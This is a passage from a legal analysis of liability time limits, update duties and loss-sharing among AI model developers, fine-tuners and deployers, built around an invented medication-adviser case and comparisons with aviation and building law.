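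The same question could arise in Britain, which still has the ten-year limit it adopted under the 1985 directive. The Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the limit. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cover whether the limit should be longer for latent harm and whether it causes difficulties for repeatedly updated products. In October 2026 its *Product liability* consultation provisionally proposed restarting the period after a substantial modification "by a producer". That wording seems to exclude changes by hobbyists, but the list of key proposals does not specify whether an earlier producer's liability would restart too.

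### A separate period for each part of an aircraft

American law on small aircraft avoids much of this uncertainty by giving each new part its own liability period. The law was a response to the near-collapse of the industry. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) records that deliveries fell from nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993. Manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits, including suits over decades-old aircraft.

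The US *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* covers aircraft certified for fewer than 20 passengers that are not in scheduled passenger service. It bars claims against the manufacturer, in its role as manufacturer, if the accident happens more than 18 years after the aircraft's delivery to its first buyer or a dealer. If a new part replaces an old one or adds to the aircraft, and that part allegedly caused the accident, a separate 18-year period starts when it is installed. The maker of a propeller fitted in year 17 can be liable until year 35, while the period for the original airframe still ends in year 18.

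AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, defends this arrangement by arguing that an aircraft with a 28-year-old airframe is not itself 28 years old, because owners have regularly replaced the parts attached to the airframe.

The Act requires the accident to happen within the liability period, whereas the Directive requires the lawsuit to begin within it. Someone injured a month before the American period ends still has the normal time to sue. Under Article 17, someone injured by Alder's model in December 2036 would have only a few weeks to sue, unless the injury was slow to appear. The American approach is fairer to the victim and reduces the manufacturer's certainty only slightly, because the ordinary limitation period ends soon afterwards.

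The Act has four exceptions. Its time limit does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the aviation regulator or withheld required information about the relevant danger. Nor does it apply to claims under a written warranty, claims for people who were not aboard, or claims for passengers travelling to receive emergency medical treatment. Someone hit by falling wreckage did not choose to fly in an old aircraft, and a patient in an air ambulance had little choice. Cedar's patient is in a similar position because the clinic chose the adviser. An AI liability statute that copied these exceptions might leave few injury claims subject to the limit.

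*A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008) reports that manufacturers generally regarded the Act as a success, and that they were again employing many workers and selling a sizable number of new light aircraft. This recovery would fit with lawsuits having held the industry back, but recession and high interest rates also hurt aircraft sales in the early 1980s, so it does not show how much the Act helped.

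The Act also led claimants who could no longer sue the manufacturer to sue others, including pilots and component makers, according to AVweb's *GARA*. A pilot injured by a defect in an old aircraft could be barred from suing its manufacturer and still be sued by passengers. If Alder's liability period ended first, claimants could sue only Birch and Cedar, whether or not they had introduced the flaw or could afford the damages.

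### Whether a fine-tune can count as a part

Reed Smith (2001), a law firm, describes a lawsuit in which the court accepted that a substantive revision of a flight manual could count as a new part and start a new liability period. A helicopter had run out of usable fuel and crashed. It was too old for an ordinary claim, but the manufacturer had issued a revised flight manual within the previous 18 years. The plaintiffs alleged that the revision failed to warn that the last two gallons in the tanks were unusable, and that the pilot miscalculated as a result.

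A fine-tune resembles the revised manual because it changes a machine's instructions but not its hardware. A removable adapter is the easiest kind to describe as a part, and full fine-tuning is harder. If all the weights count as one replaced part, Birch would get a new liability period even for flaws it left untouched, but if none of them count as replaced, it would get no new period.

One possible solution, based on the manual example, is to treat the change itself as the part. A revision that removed a warning should start a new period for claims over that warning, but it should not restart the period for a warning that had been missing since the first edition. In the earlier comparison, Alder's model gave 2 dangerous answers in 10,000 and Birch's gave 60. Birch's period would cover the added dangerous answers, and Alder's would cover the original ones.

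This works only when an expert can separate Alder's contribution from Birch's. Investigators can often recover a broken propeller from a crash site, but a dangerous answer may come from a tendency in Alder's weights that Birch's data strengthened. If neither contribution would have caused the injury alone, both periods are relevant. The claim against each party should then depend on that party's own date, which is the narrower reading of Article 17. Requiring the court to identify a single responsible part first would create more disputes than it settled.

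AOPA's argument for separate periods is also weaker for models. Aircraft owners replace worn parts, so the original maker's contribution shrinks over time. A base model's weights don't wear out, so Birch's adviser in 2034 may depend on Alder's training as much as it did on the day Birch released it.

### Four possible starting points

A legislature that wanted a rule for models could count from the publication of the weights, the end of the developer's control, each new deployment, or the discovery of the flaw. Three invented cases show how much the choice matters:

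- A company finds Alder's 2027 weights in January 2036 and becomes the first to build them into a product. A flaw in the weights injures someone in June 2037.
- Five companies fine-tune Alder's model in turn, each starting from the previous version, and release their versions in 2029, 2031, 2033, 2035 and 2037. In 2038 the last version injures someone because of a flaw that was already in Alder's model.
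- A developer keeps its model on its own servers from January 2027 and makes a small update every month. An error that it introduced in 2035 injures a user in 2038.

The table shows whether the injured person could still sue the original developer. The first three rows use a ten-year period, and the last uses three years from discovery with no final cut-off.

| Starting point | First deployed in year nine | Five fine-tunes | Hosted and updated |
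|---|---|---|---|
| First release | No | No | No, unless an update restarts it |
| End of control | No | No | Yes |
| Each new deployment | Yes, until 2046 | Yes, until at least 2047 | Yes |
| Discovery of the flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The date of first release is easy to prove, and starting the liability period then leaves fewer gaps than one might infer from the table. In the first case, the company that built the product is a manufacturer with its own ten-year period. In the second, the first fine-tuner's period runs until 2039 and the fifth's until 2047, if each made a substantial modification. The injured person still has someone to sue, but it may be a small company that has never tested the base model.

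Even the date of release is less certain for a model than for a building. For physical goods, EU law counts from the release of the individual item. If a kettle first goes on sale in 2035, its ten years run until 2045, even if the maker sold the first kettle of that design in 2020. It is unclear whether each download of a model is a separate item. The January 2037 date assumes that Alder released the model once, as a single product. If each download is a separate item, and Birch downloaded its copy in June 2028, the period for that copy would last until June 2038. Every download would start a new period for as long as Alder left the file online.

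A rule based on first release works worst for the hosted model. By 2038 the developer has made more than 130 updates, and little of the original may remain. Recital 40 of the Directive addresses part of the problem by treating a substantial update as a new release on the day the developer makes it. But under Recital 58, smaller updates don't change the period. If no single update is substantial, the ten years end in January 2037, while the developer is still running the model, earning money from it and able to correct it. Courts could avoid this by adding up the updates, but the Directive doesn't require this.

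Starting the liability period when the developer's control over the model ends would solve this problem and fit the rest of the Directive better. Under Article 7, courts already consider how safe the product was when it left the manufacturer's control, and under Article 11 a manufacturer remains liable for defects that later arise from software within its control. But the period in Article 17 still starts at release, so a developer can be liable for a bad update in December 2036 but not for an identical one two months later.

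A developer who releases open weights normally loses control of them at publication, so the first two starting points give the same date. The patient's lawyers might dispute this, because the Directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, and Alder can always publish a corrected version. But Alder cannot install that version on anyone else's machine, and if the ability to post a new file counted as control, the period might never begin.

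This starting point also gives developers a questionable incentive to publish their weights. A company that publishes starts its ten-year period at once, even though publication is irreversible, while a company that keeps control of its model remains exposed to liability. This may be tolerable, because a company that hosts its model can limit its exposure by fixing flaws and withdrawing old versions. Still, the incentive is a reason not to make the period for open weights too short.

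Starting a ten-year liability period at each deployment treats late users the same as early ones, but it lets other people decide how long the developer, Alder, remains liable. If a clinic installed the 2027 model in 2050, Alder could be held liable until 2060. The rule makes more sense for the deployer, or for a developer that approves each deployment and charges for it.

The fairest starting point for someone injured by a hidden flaw is the date that person discovers it. If the three-year period ran from the first published report of the flaw, a paper published in 2030 could end the patient's claim in 2033, a year before the injury. Starting from the injured person's discovery avoids this but sets no final date. The Directive starts its three-year period at discovery and its ten-year period at release.

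### Testing the argument for a time limit

The argument for ending a developer's liability after a fixed time has three premises:

1. Evidence decays, so old claims are hard to judge fairly.
2. The developer loses control of the model.
3. Later modifiers contribute more to the harm as time passes.

The first premise is weaker for models than for buildings. An engineer who tests a wall after 20 years is testing concrete that has weathered for 20 years. Digital weights do not wear out, so an expert in 2047 could still run the comparison that Hacker and Holweg suggest, using an exact copy of Alder's 2027 model and the same 10,000 dosing questions. Different hardware or software might change individual answers, but the error rate should barely change. The expert would also want the original software to limit those differences.

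Other evidence does get lost over time. Cedar may have lost its record of the patient's conversation or overwritten its drug database, and Alder's engineers may have forgotten why they skipped a test. These losses affect a negligence claim more than a strict liability claim, because negligence depends on what people knew and did. Under strict liability, Alder may have to prove that its model did not contain the defect at release, but unlike a French builder who has lost its records, it can do so by testing a stored copy. A developer that deleted its only copy has a much weaker objection to a claim being brought late.

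Recital 57 gives two further reasons for the ten-year period: products age and safety standards rise. Models do become outdated, since one trained in 2026 will not include a drug warning issued in 2033, but that gap is not a defect that existed at release. Rising standards create a risk of hindsight, because a judge in 2036 may overestimate what developers could do in 2027. The Directive already requires courts to consider when the product left its maker's control, and a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. A cut-off adds protection if judges misapply those rules.

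Loss of control is a real problem for open-weight developers, but it does not explain why liability should end after ten years. Alder lost control in January 2027, and its position will be the same in 2037. If lost control excused Alder, it would do so from the first day. The argument that Alder should answer for its decision to release also depends on that loss being permanent. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in AI regulation. The developer of a hosted model keeps control while the service is running, so the loss-of-control argument does not apply during that time.

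The third premise is true on average but may be false for a particular patient. Suppose each fine-tune has a 30% chance of removing a flaw in the base model, independently of the others. The chance that the flaw survives five fine-tunes is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so most injuries from the fifth version would have nothing to do with it. But the average is irrelevant when an expert can show that the flaw caused the injury. A cut-off avoids the cost of separating well-founded claims from weak ones by barring both.

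The cost of defending claims is the better argument for a limit. Alder, like a retired architect, would have to pay even to defeat a bad claim, and it cannot easily insure against claims from users it has never heard of. Distant liability also does little to improve a developer's decisions. At an interest rate of 10%, a €1 million claim due in 20 years has a present value of about €149,000, so a developer choosing its safety tests today will give it much less weight than a claim due now. But a person injured in year 20 still needs compensation from someone.

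### How long the period should last

A liability period of two or three years is probably too short, even though developers often replace their best models within months. Businesses can keep using a model long after its developer has lost interest in it, especially if replacing it means testing a medical product again. In the running case, a period of three years from release would have ended Alder's liability in January 2030, perhaps before Cedar had treated anyone with the adviser.

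Quick replacement of models does not require a short liability period. Suppose a model's use falls each year to a fraction $r$ of the previous year's. The share of its total use that happens after $t$ years is then $r^t$. If use halves every year, about 12.5% occurs after three years and 0.1% after ten. A ten-year period then adds little to the developer's liability compared with a five-year one, because hardly anyone still uses the model after five years. If use falls by only 20% a year, about 51% occurs after three years and 11% after ten. A short period would then exclude a large share of the injuries, assuming that injuries are proportional to use.

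Open-weight models are hard to insure because nobody knows in advance how their use will change over time. Copies circulate without the developer's knowledge, and a derivative may remain popular after people stop using the original. A fixed limit on the liability period gives the insurer an end date, but the insurer still lacks usage figures.

Legislatures have rarely based the length of a period on such evidence. The aviation bill, US Congress's *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1993*, initially proposed 15 years, and the final law set 18. The Directive kept the ten years of its 1985 predecessor, which was written with physical goods in mind. Ten years is a defensible compromise for models, but nothing about software makes it the right number.

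No published proposal seems to include a time limit designed specifically for models. The Law Commission comes closest. It would treat AI systems as products, which would bring them under the general ten-year limit, with the reset for substantial modifications and a 25-year limit for latent harm. Its consultation closes in January 2027, and it expects to make final recommendations late that year.

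The model bill by Tsalidis contains no limitation or repose period of its own. It would apply to harm that occurs after it takes effect, however old the model is. The bill does exclude people whose contributions were too "temporally or functionally remote" from the harm, and courts dividing the loss among defendants must consider how close each defendant's actions were to the harm. A court could therefore treat a minor contribution from 2027 differently from a trigger planted that same year, but only after a lawsuit about both.

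Existing state law may also limit how long claims can be brought under the bill. Some states have repose periods that cover products generally, and these could apply to frontier models because the bill makes them products "for all purposes" of a state's product liability law. A patient might then be able to sue over the same model in one state but not in another, as already happens with claims over buildings.

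## Duties to maintain a building and duties to maintain a model

Over ten years of liability, a developer may well find and fix a flaw in its model, but the fix protects nobody until the people running the model install it. Construction law divides this kind of work between the builder, who must return to fix mistakes for a limited period, and the owner, who maintains the building after that.

### Repairs by the builder, upkeep by the owner

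Most English building contracts set a defects period, often six or twelve months from when the building is ready for use. If the owner reports a fault in that time, the contractor has to return and fix it at its own expense. The owner usually holds back a few per cent of the price until the contractor has done so.

Having the original contractor repair defects suits both sides, because the contractor knows the building and can normally fix it more cheaply than a stranger could. In *Pearce & High v Baxter* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that an owner who never gives the contractor the chance can still claim damages, but no more than the repair would have cost the contractor. If the contractor could have stopped a leak for £2,000 and the owner pays another firm £3,500, the owner bears the extra £1,500.

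According to Designing Buildings' *Latent defects*, once the period ends, the owner can no longer insist that the contractor repair newly reported faults and has to sue for damages instead. Each later owner takes on responsibility for maintaining the structure, despite having had no part in building it.

Neglect can weaken an owner's claim. If a roof leaked only because the owner let leaves block the gutters, the builder did not cause the damage and owes nothing. If the builder also installed gutters that were too small, an English court can reduce the damages in a negligence claim to reflect the owner's share of the fault. An owner who finds a defect must also take reasonable steps to limit the loss. If a £5,000 repair in spring would have stopped a ceiling from collapsing in winter, the builder will probably not have to pay for the ceiling.

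California's law on defects in new homes has a similar rule. A builder is not liable to the extent that the owner caused the damage by ignoring the builder's recommendations or commonly accepted maintenance. To rely on its own maintenance schedule, the builder must show that the owner had it in writing and that it was reasonable at the time. Both conditions would suit notices about models. A warning that never reached Birch, or that Birch had no practical way to follow, should not count against it.

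These defences concern owners' claims for their own losses. They do not extend to claims by a passer-by hit by a falling tile or by Cedar's patient, because neither of them neglected any maintenance.

### Safety records for higher-risk buildings

The Building Safety Act 2022 goes further for higher-risk buildings in England, which are blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. It places duties on an "accountable person", meaning whoever owns the common parts, such as the stairs and outside walls, or has to repair them. This person or company must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and report serious safety incidents to the regulator. If a building has several accountable persons, the one responsible for its structure and exterior must also register it.

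Whoever maintains a building needs records of what it contains. While a higher-risk building is being built, the client, designers and contractors must keep a digital record, known as the golden thread, of the design, the materials and any changes. At completion, the client hands it to the accountable person, who must keep it up to date and pass it to any successor. The idea came from a review after the Grenfell fire, which found that owners often lacked reliable information about what their buildings contained.

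No comparable record follows a model from company to company, though the AI Act requires parts of one. Alder must keep its technical documentation current and inform companies that build on its model, because the Act's exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. If Birch's adviser is a high-risk system, Birch must keep its own documentation for ten years after release, and Cedar must keep the adviser's logs for at least six months. If Cedar kept them only that long, it could delete the log of the conversation that injured the patient in 2034 before the patient understood in June 2035 what had happened.

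The Product Liability Directive gives companies some reason to build logging into their products. Recital 46, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, extends the presumption of defect to products that lack a legally required logging function. This would help the patient if Birch had built the adviser without logging, but not if Cedar had deleted the logs.

### Whether publishing weights leaves the developer in control

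The European Union's Directive makes some manufacturers liable for the consequences of not updating a product, although Recital 51 confirms that it does not oblige anyone to do so. Under Article 11(2)(c), a manufacturer cannot rely on the defence that a defect arose after release if the cause was a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within its control. Under Article 4(5)(b), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

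A model can become unsafe when the world around it changes, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a regulator warns in 2033 that two common drugs are dangerous together, and Birch's adviser still recommends the combination in 2034. The advice was sound in March 2029. But people can reasonably expect a medication adviser on the market to keep up with drug warnings, and Birch can send Cedar a new version at any time. So Birch could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release.

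Alder's position is less certain if the problem lies in the base model, for example because someone has found a new way to defeat its safeguards. Read literally, Article 4(5)(b) covers supplying updates, not installing them, so Alder has control because it can post corrected weights at any time. But Recital 51 rules out liability for missing updates if either supply or installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, and gives the example of an owner who does not install an update.

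The two provisions are consistent if Alder is liable for failing to publish a fix but not for other people's failure to install one. Alder could then argue that its failure to publish made no difference, because Birch would have ignored a fix.

This reading still overstates what Alder can do for Birch's customers. A phone can install its maker's update overnight, but a corrected base model leaves Birch's adviser exactly as it was. Birch would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights, or try a shortcut and add Alder's correction to its own version:

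$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{Birch}} + (\theta_{\text{fixed}} - \theta_{\text{Alder}})$$

Each $\theta$ stands for a full set of weights. If a particular weight is 0.50 in Alder's original, 0.47 in the corrected model and 0.52 in Birch's adviser, the adviser's new value is 0.49. The sum is quick to compute, but the fix may not work in the adviser and may damage its medical skills. Only Birch can turn Alder's correction into an update for the adviser, so Alder can probably supply updates only for the base model.

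Courts have a reason to interpret "control" carefully, because the word also affects the dates they use to judge a product's safety and the state of scientific knowledge. If the ability to post a file counted as control, a court could judge Alder's 2027 model by what was known in 2034. A developer that disbanded its model team might then be better off than one that kept engineers ready to fix problems.

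One solution is to treat a developer as keeping control only while it runs an update service that users have joined. That would match the facts better, but it would give developers a reason not to offer such a service. It seems preferable to accept that Alder controls the supply of fixes for its own base model, but to deny that this gives it control of the copies for every other purpose. This distinction is difficult to draw because the Directive has a single definition of control, which no court has yet interpreted.

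### How far the Cyber Resilience Act reaches models

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network, and it requires manufacturers to provide security updates. A manufacturer that fails to provide them may be strictly liable under product liability law for the resulting damage, according to the Act's *Recital 31*, as reproduced by Prighter.

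A manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Each security update must stay available for ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A manufacturer may limit its fixes to the newest version only if users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. A model developer may find this condition hard to meet, because a customer that has fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again.

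Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an attacker exploiting a vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users what they can do. Cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that the first two deadlines run from when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. The official reporting platform does not record that moment, so companies need their own evidence of it.

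Weights may not count as software, which the Act defines as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". They are numbers, but they are useless without code to run them, and the files that people download as a model can themselves contain malicious code. *AI in every product*, by the law firm CMS, reports that researchers found around 100 models on one large repository that ran malicious code when loaded. The firm treats a company as a manufacturer if it builds a model into its own product and sells that product under its own name. It also regards fine-tuning as a strong sign of substantial modification.

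The Act also treats downloaded and hosted models differently. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, the Act covers software that runs on the user's side but not software that the user only accesses remotely. The Act may therefore cover open weights but not a hosted chatbot, even though a developer could patch the chatbot within the hour and cannot patch weights on other people's machines.

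Open-source software falls under the EU Cyber Resilience Act only if its maker monetises it, for example by charging for it or using it to sell other services. Lighter rules apply to open-source stewards, organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use but are not their manufacturers. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. According to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, its further duties depend on the kind of support it gives. A steward that contributes engineers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and one that provides infrastructure must report severe incidents.

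The table assumes that weights are software.

| Release | Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Downloadable model, monetised and released after 11 December 2027 | Full duties, including the support period |
| Alder's base model, monetised and released in January 2027 | Reporting only, unless someone substantially modifies it from December 2027 |
| Unmonetised open-source model with a continuing supporter | Steward's duties |
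| Unmonetised open-source model that its maker has abandoned | None |
| Hosted model that users reach through a browser | Usually none |
| Birch's adviser, if it is a medical device | None, because medical devices have their own rules |

Alder released the model eleven months too early for the support period to apply. If Birch modifies the model in 2029 and sells the result, Birch, not Alder, has the duties for that version. The gap is worse for abandoned models, because a company that uploads a model and then stops supporting it has fewer duties than one that continues to support it.

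Even when the Act applies, it covers only flaws that an attacker could exploit, such as a planted trigger that makes a model leak patient records. It would not cover a tendency to recommend the wrong dose to people with kidney disease, because no attacker is involved. The reporting duty is narrower still, since it requires reliable evidence that someone exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. People who strip the safeguards from their own copy of Alder's model therefore do not trigger that duty.

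Alder has a broader duty under the AI Act. Developers of models with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. If the medical device rules cover the adviser, they require Birch to monitor it in use and correct it. Both sets of rules fit the patient's case better than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

### American duties to warn and to recall

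American law imposes no general duty to update a product, but many states require a manufacturer to warn people about dangers it discovers after the sale. In an early case, General Motors learned that the power brakes on the 1953 Buick could fail. It told its dealers to repair the cars that came in but did not warn the owners. An employee at one garage forgot that a car's brakes had failed, drove the car and crushed a mechanic's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the Michigan Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to warn the owners, and that a jury could find it liable despite the employee's mistake.

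The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a later summary of American law than the one that contains section 449, asks whether a reasonable seller would have given a warning after the sale. It sets four conditions:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- the seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
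- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Once Alder knows that its model gives dangerous doses, only the second and third conditions are in doubt. Car makers can find owners through registration records, but Alder has no complete record of who has its weights, because strangers can copy them from one another. It can still identify some users, such as companies that registered, bought support or published a derivative that names its base model. It can also post a notice where people download the weights, which costs almost nothing. A developer that collects no contact details should not benefit much from not knowing who its users are, although asking for those details would deter some users with good reasons for privacy.

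The duty to recall is much narrower. Under the same Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government orders a recall or the seller chooses to carry one out, and the seller then acts unreasonably. In a 1993 case about a farm cultivator, the Kansas Supreme Court accepted a duty to warn of a life-threatening defect but left recalls to legislatures and regulators, which it considered better able to weigh the costs.

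Germany's negligence rules may matter more to Alder, since it released its model in the EU. Manufacturers there must monitor their products after sale. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice extended this duty to dangers from combining a product with another company's accessories. The case concerned a Honda motorcycle that became unstable when fitted with another maker's windshield fairing. A fine-tune alters a model far more than a fairing alters a motorcycle, and there are many more fine-tunes than accessories. Alder could hardly test them all, but it could be expected to follow reports about the popular ones.

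### Upkeep after the weights are public

Publishing a corrected version is the most useful thing a developer can do, and the Directive is written to avoid discouraging it. Under its rules, a product is not defective merely because a better product or an update is released later. The patient's lawyers could still use Alder's fix as evidence that the flaw existed and that someone could repair it. But they could show that the flaw existed without the fix, by testing the old weights, which anyone can download.

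Security notices can also help attackers. If Alder announces that a certain phrase switches off its model's refusals, everyone who reads the notice can use the phrase against people who have not updated. Software companies reduce this risk by warning major customers privately before they publish details. Alder could do the same for Birch, but it could not delay the public notice for long, because users it does not know about will learn of the danger only when the notice is published.

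Hosting sites can help by removing a dangerous model or putting a warning on its page. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* recommends that developers and hosting services decide in advance when to stop hosting a model or change its licence to limit further use, and that outsiders have channels for reporting incidents. These measures mostly affect people who have not yet downloaded the model. Removal can also harm honest users if it leaves them without a trustworthy place to find the warning and the corrected version. The Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers keep old software in a public archive as long as they clearly explain the risks, which seems a good compromise for models with ordinary flaws but would be a bad one for a model that helps people make weapons.

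Ending distribution of an open-weight model falls short of a recall. Casper and colleagues note that it can make the model much harder to obtain, but that no reliable method prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Changing the licence has similar limits. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited this.

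A court therefore cannot blame Alder for failing to retrieve its weights in 2031, but it can ask whether Alder considered that risk in 2027, when it still had a choice. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models takes a similar approach. Because open weights are so difficult to monitor after release, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

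### What modifiers and deployers should do

Most of the remaining upkeep falls to the companies that run the copies. Birch should subscribe to notices about its base model, just as a building owner reads the boiler manual. It should also report any flaws it finds to the model's developer. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to tell the component's maker and share any fix it has written. The Act may not cover Birch's adviser, but the practice makes sense for any flaw, because other companies are probably using the same weights.

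Birch should test each fix before releasing it, because a fix can make some answers worse. Suppose Alder's correction cuts the error rate from 40% to 5% on questions about kidney patients but raises it from 1% to 3% on questions about children's doses. If clinics ask 500 questions about kidney patients and 5,000 about children's doses each month, wrong answers fall from 200 to 25 in the first group and rise from 50 to 150 in the second, a net drop of 75. If testing shows this, Birch might use the corrected model only for kidney patients.

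Testing takes time, so a delay of several weeks may be reasonable, but that doesn't mean the old version should keep answering in the meantime. Birch can block questions about kidney patients within a day or send them to a pharmacist, and a court should be much less patient with a company that did neither.

Cedar's duties are simpler. The AI Act requires those who deploy a high-risk system to follow its instructions, monitor how it works, and suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Cedar should also rerun its test cases after each update, because an update that suits most clinics may interact badly with Cedar's drug database or system prompt.

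A developer that retires old versions of a model needs to say when support for each one will end. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to state the month and year, and Birch could do the same for every version of its adviser even if the Act does not apply. If Cedar kept using a version after that date, it would at least know that Birch was no longer looking for flaws in it.

### A fix that nobody installs

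Suppose Alder discovers in March 2031 that its model often recommends dangerous doses for people with kidney disease, a flaw present since January 2027. Alder publishes corrected weights and a clear notice, and writes to Birch, which had registered its download. Birch files the letter without acting on it. Cedar's safety officer reads about the flaw in a pharmacy journal and assumes Birch will deal with it. In 2034 the unchanged adviser recommends a dangerous dose for a patient with kidney disease.

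Under the Directive, the fix does little to reduce Alder's liability. If the base model was defective at release, Alder cannot claim that the defect arose later, so Article 11(2)(c) and the question of control are irrelevant. Recital 51 excuses a manufacturer from liability for an update that the owner fails to install, but this does not cure an original defect. Because Birch and Cedar are third parties, their failures do not reduce what Alder owes the patient. Recital 55 allows a reduction if injured people negligently fail to install an update, but the patient had nothing to install.

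Alder would do better to argue that a general-purpose model with this weakness was not defective, or that the defect in the adviser is due to Birch's design. The notice supports the second argument, because by 2031 Birch knew that the base model was unsuitable for kidney patients but kept offering the adviser for them.

The date of the flaw would matter more if the flaw were a hidden trigger that nobody could have found in 2027. Alder could then use the development-risk defence, provided that its control of the model ended at release. If a court decided that Alder still had control because it could post corrected weights, the discovery of the trigger in 2031 would defeat the defence. Alder would then lose the defence because it was able to help its users, which is another reason to interpret control narrowly.

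In negligence, the fix can decide the case. If Alder tested carefully in 2027 and warned promptly in 2031, it has probably taken reasonable care. If it carelessly skipped the kidney tests before release, the later warning does not undo that mistake, and Alder would have to argue that Birch's decision to ignore a direct letter was a superseding cause. *Comstock* gives only limited guidance, because General Motors had not warned the owners. A court might well distinguish an employee who forgets for a moment from a company that does nothing for three years. Pennsylvania's highest court, which held contractors liable although the city knew about the crumbling steps, would probably be less persuaded by Alder's argument.

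A delay by Alder might make no difference to this patient's claim. If Alder had found the flaw in 2029 and kept quiet until 2031, that would have been wrong, and someone injured in 2030 could have a strong claim. But this patient was injured three years after the notice, and Birch would probably have filed away an earlier notice without acting on it too.

Birch has the weakest position. It is liable under the Directive as the adviser's manufacturer, and its inaction after the letter is strong evidence of negligence. It could still dispute whether the fix would have helped. An expert could fine-tune the corrected weights on Birch's records, then ask the old and rebuilt advisers the patient's question 10,000 times each. If the old adviser gives the dangerous dose 3,800 times and the rebuilt one 150 times, following the notice would have prevented about 96% of these errors. If the rebuilt one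 still gives it 3,500 times, the adviser was learning the same mistake from Birch's own records, and the fix would have prevented only about 8%. That result would weaken the claim that ignoring the letter caused the injury, but Birch would still be responsible for its records.

Cedar is probably liable only in negligence. Clinics cannot retrain a model, and a clinic that had never heard of the flaw would have a good defence, especially if Birch had concealed which base model it used. But Cedar's safety officer did know about the flaw, and could have told doctors that afternoon to stop using the adviser for kidney patients.

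## Sharing the loss among developer, modifier and deployer

If Alder, Birch and Cedar are all liable for the patient's injury, a court has to decide what each owes. Suppose it values the loss at €1,000,000 and finds Alder responsible for 50%, Birch for 40% and Cedar for 10%. By then Birch is insolvent and can pay nothing.

Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the whole sum from any of the three companies. Whichever company pays can then claim contribution, which is reimbursement from the others for their shares. Under proportionate liability, each company owes the patient only its own share, so the patient can't recover Birch's share from the other two.

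| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pays | €833,333 | €500,000 |
| Birch pays | €0 | €0 |
| Cedar pays | €166,667 | €100,000 |
| Patient receives | €1,000,000 | €600,000 |

In the first column, Alder and Cedar split Birch's €400,000 five to one, in proportion to their own shares. This is the normal rule in German and French law.

If all three companies could pay, the two rules would give the same result. The choice between them therefore mostly determines who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay. The patient had no say in who built the adviser, but Alder chose to release its model to strangers and Cedar chose Birch as a supplier.

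The rule can still be harsh on Cedar. If Alder had no assets that a European court could reach, Cedar would have to pay the full €1,000,000 despite bearing only a tenth of the responsibility. Some American states try to avoid this by limiting joint liability to defendants with a large share of the responsibility. In Texas, it generally applies only to a defendant responsible for more than 50%. Alder would owe €500,000 there at exactly 50% but the full €1,000,000 at 51%, although no court can measure responsibility to the nearest percentage point.

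### Joint liability in the Directive and the model bill

Article 12 of the European Union's Directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if they are liable under it for the same damage. The patient could therefore collect the full sum from Alder if Alder's base model was defective. Cedar only deployed the model, so it probably falls outside the Directive, and its joint liability would depend on national negligence law. Alder could not deduct Cedar's 10% from what it owes the patient, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution does not reduce liability. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the award.

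Article 14 lets a company that has paid the patient seek reimbursement from the others under national law, with one exception. A manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product cannot seek reimbursement from the software's maker if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it released the software and the manufacturer agreed by contract to waive the right.

A small enterprise in EU law has fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A laboratory with 45 employees, €5 million of sales and €200 million from investors could meet that test, even though it could afford to train a large model. The Directive partly addresses this by also counting a company's partner and linked enterprises, so a small subsidiary of a large technology company would not qualify.

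The waiver gives the small company only limited protection, because the patient can still sue it for the whole loss. If Alder were small and Birch had waived recourse, Alder would be protected when the patient sued Birch. But if Birch were insolvent, the patient could sue Alder instead.

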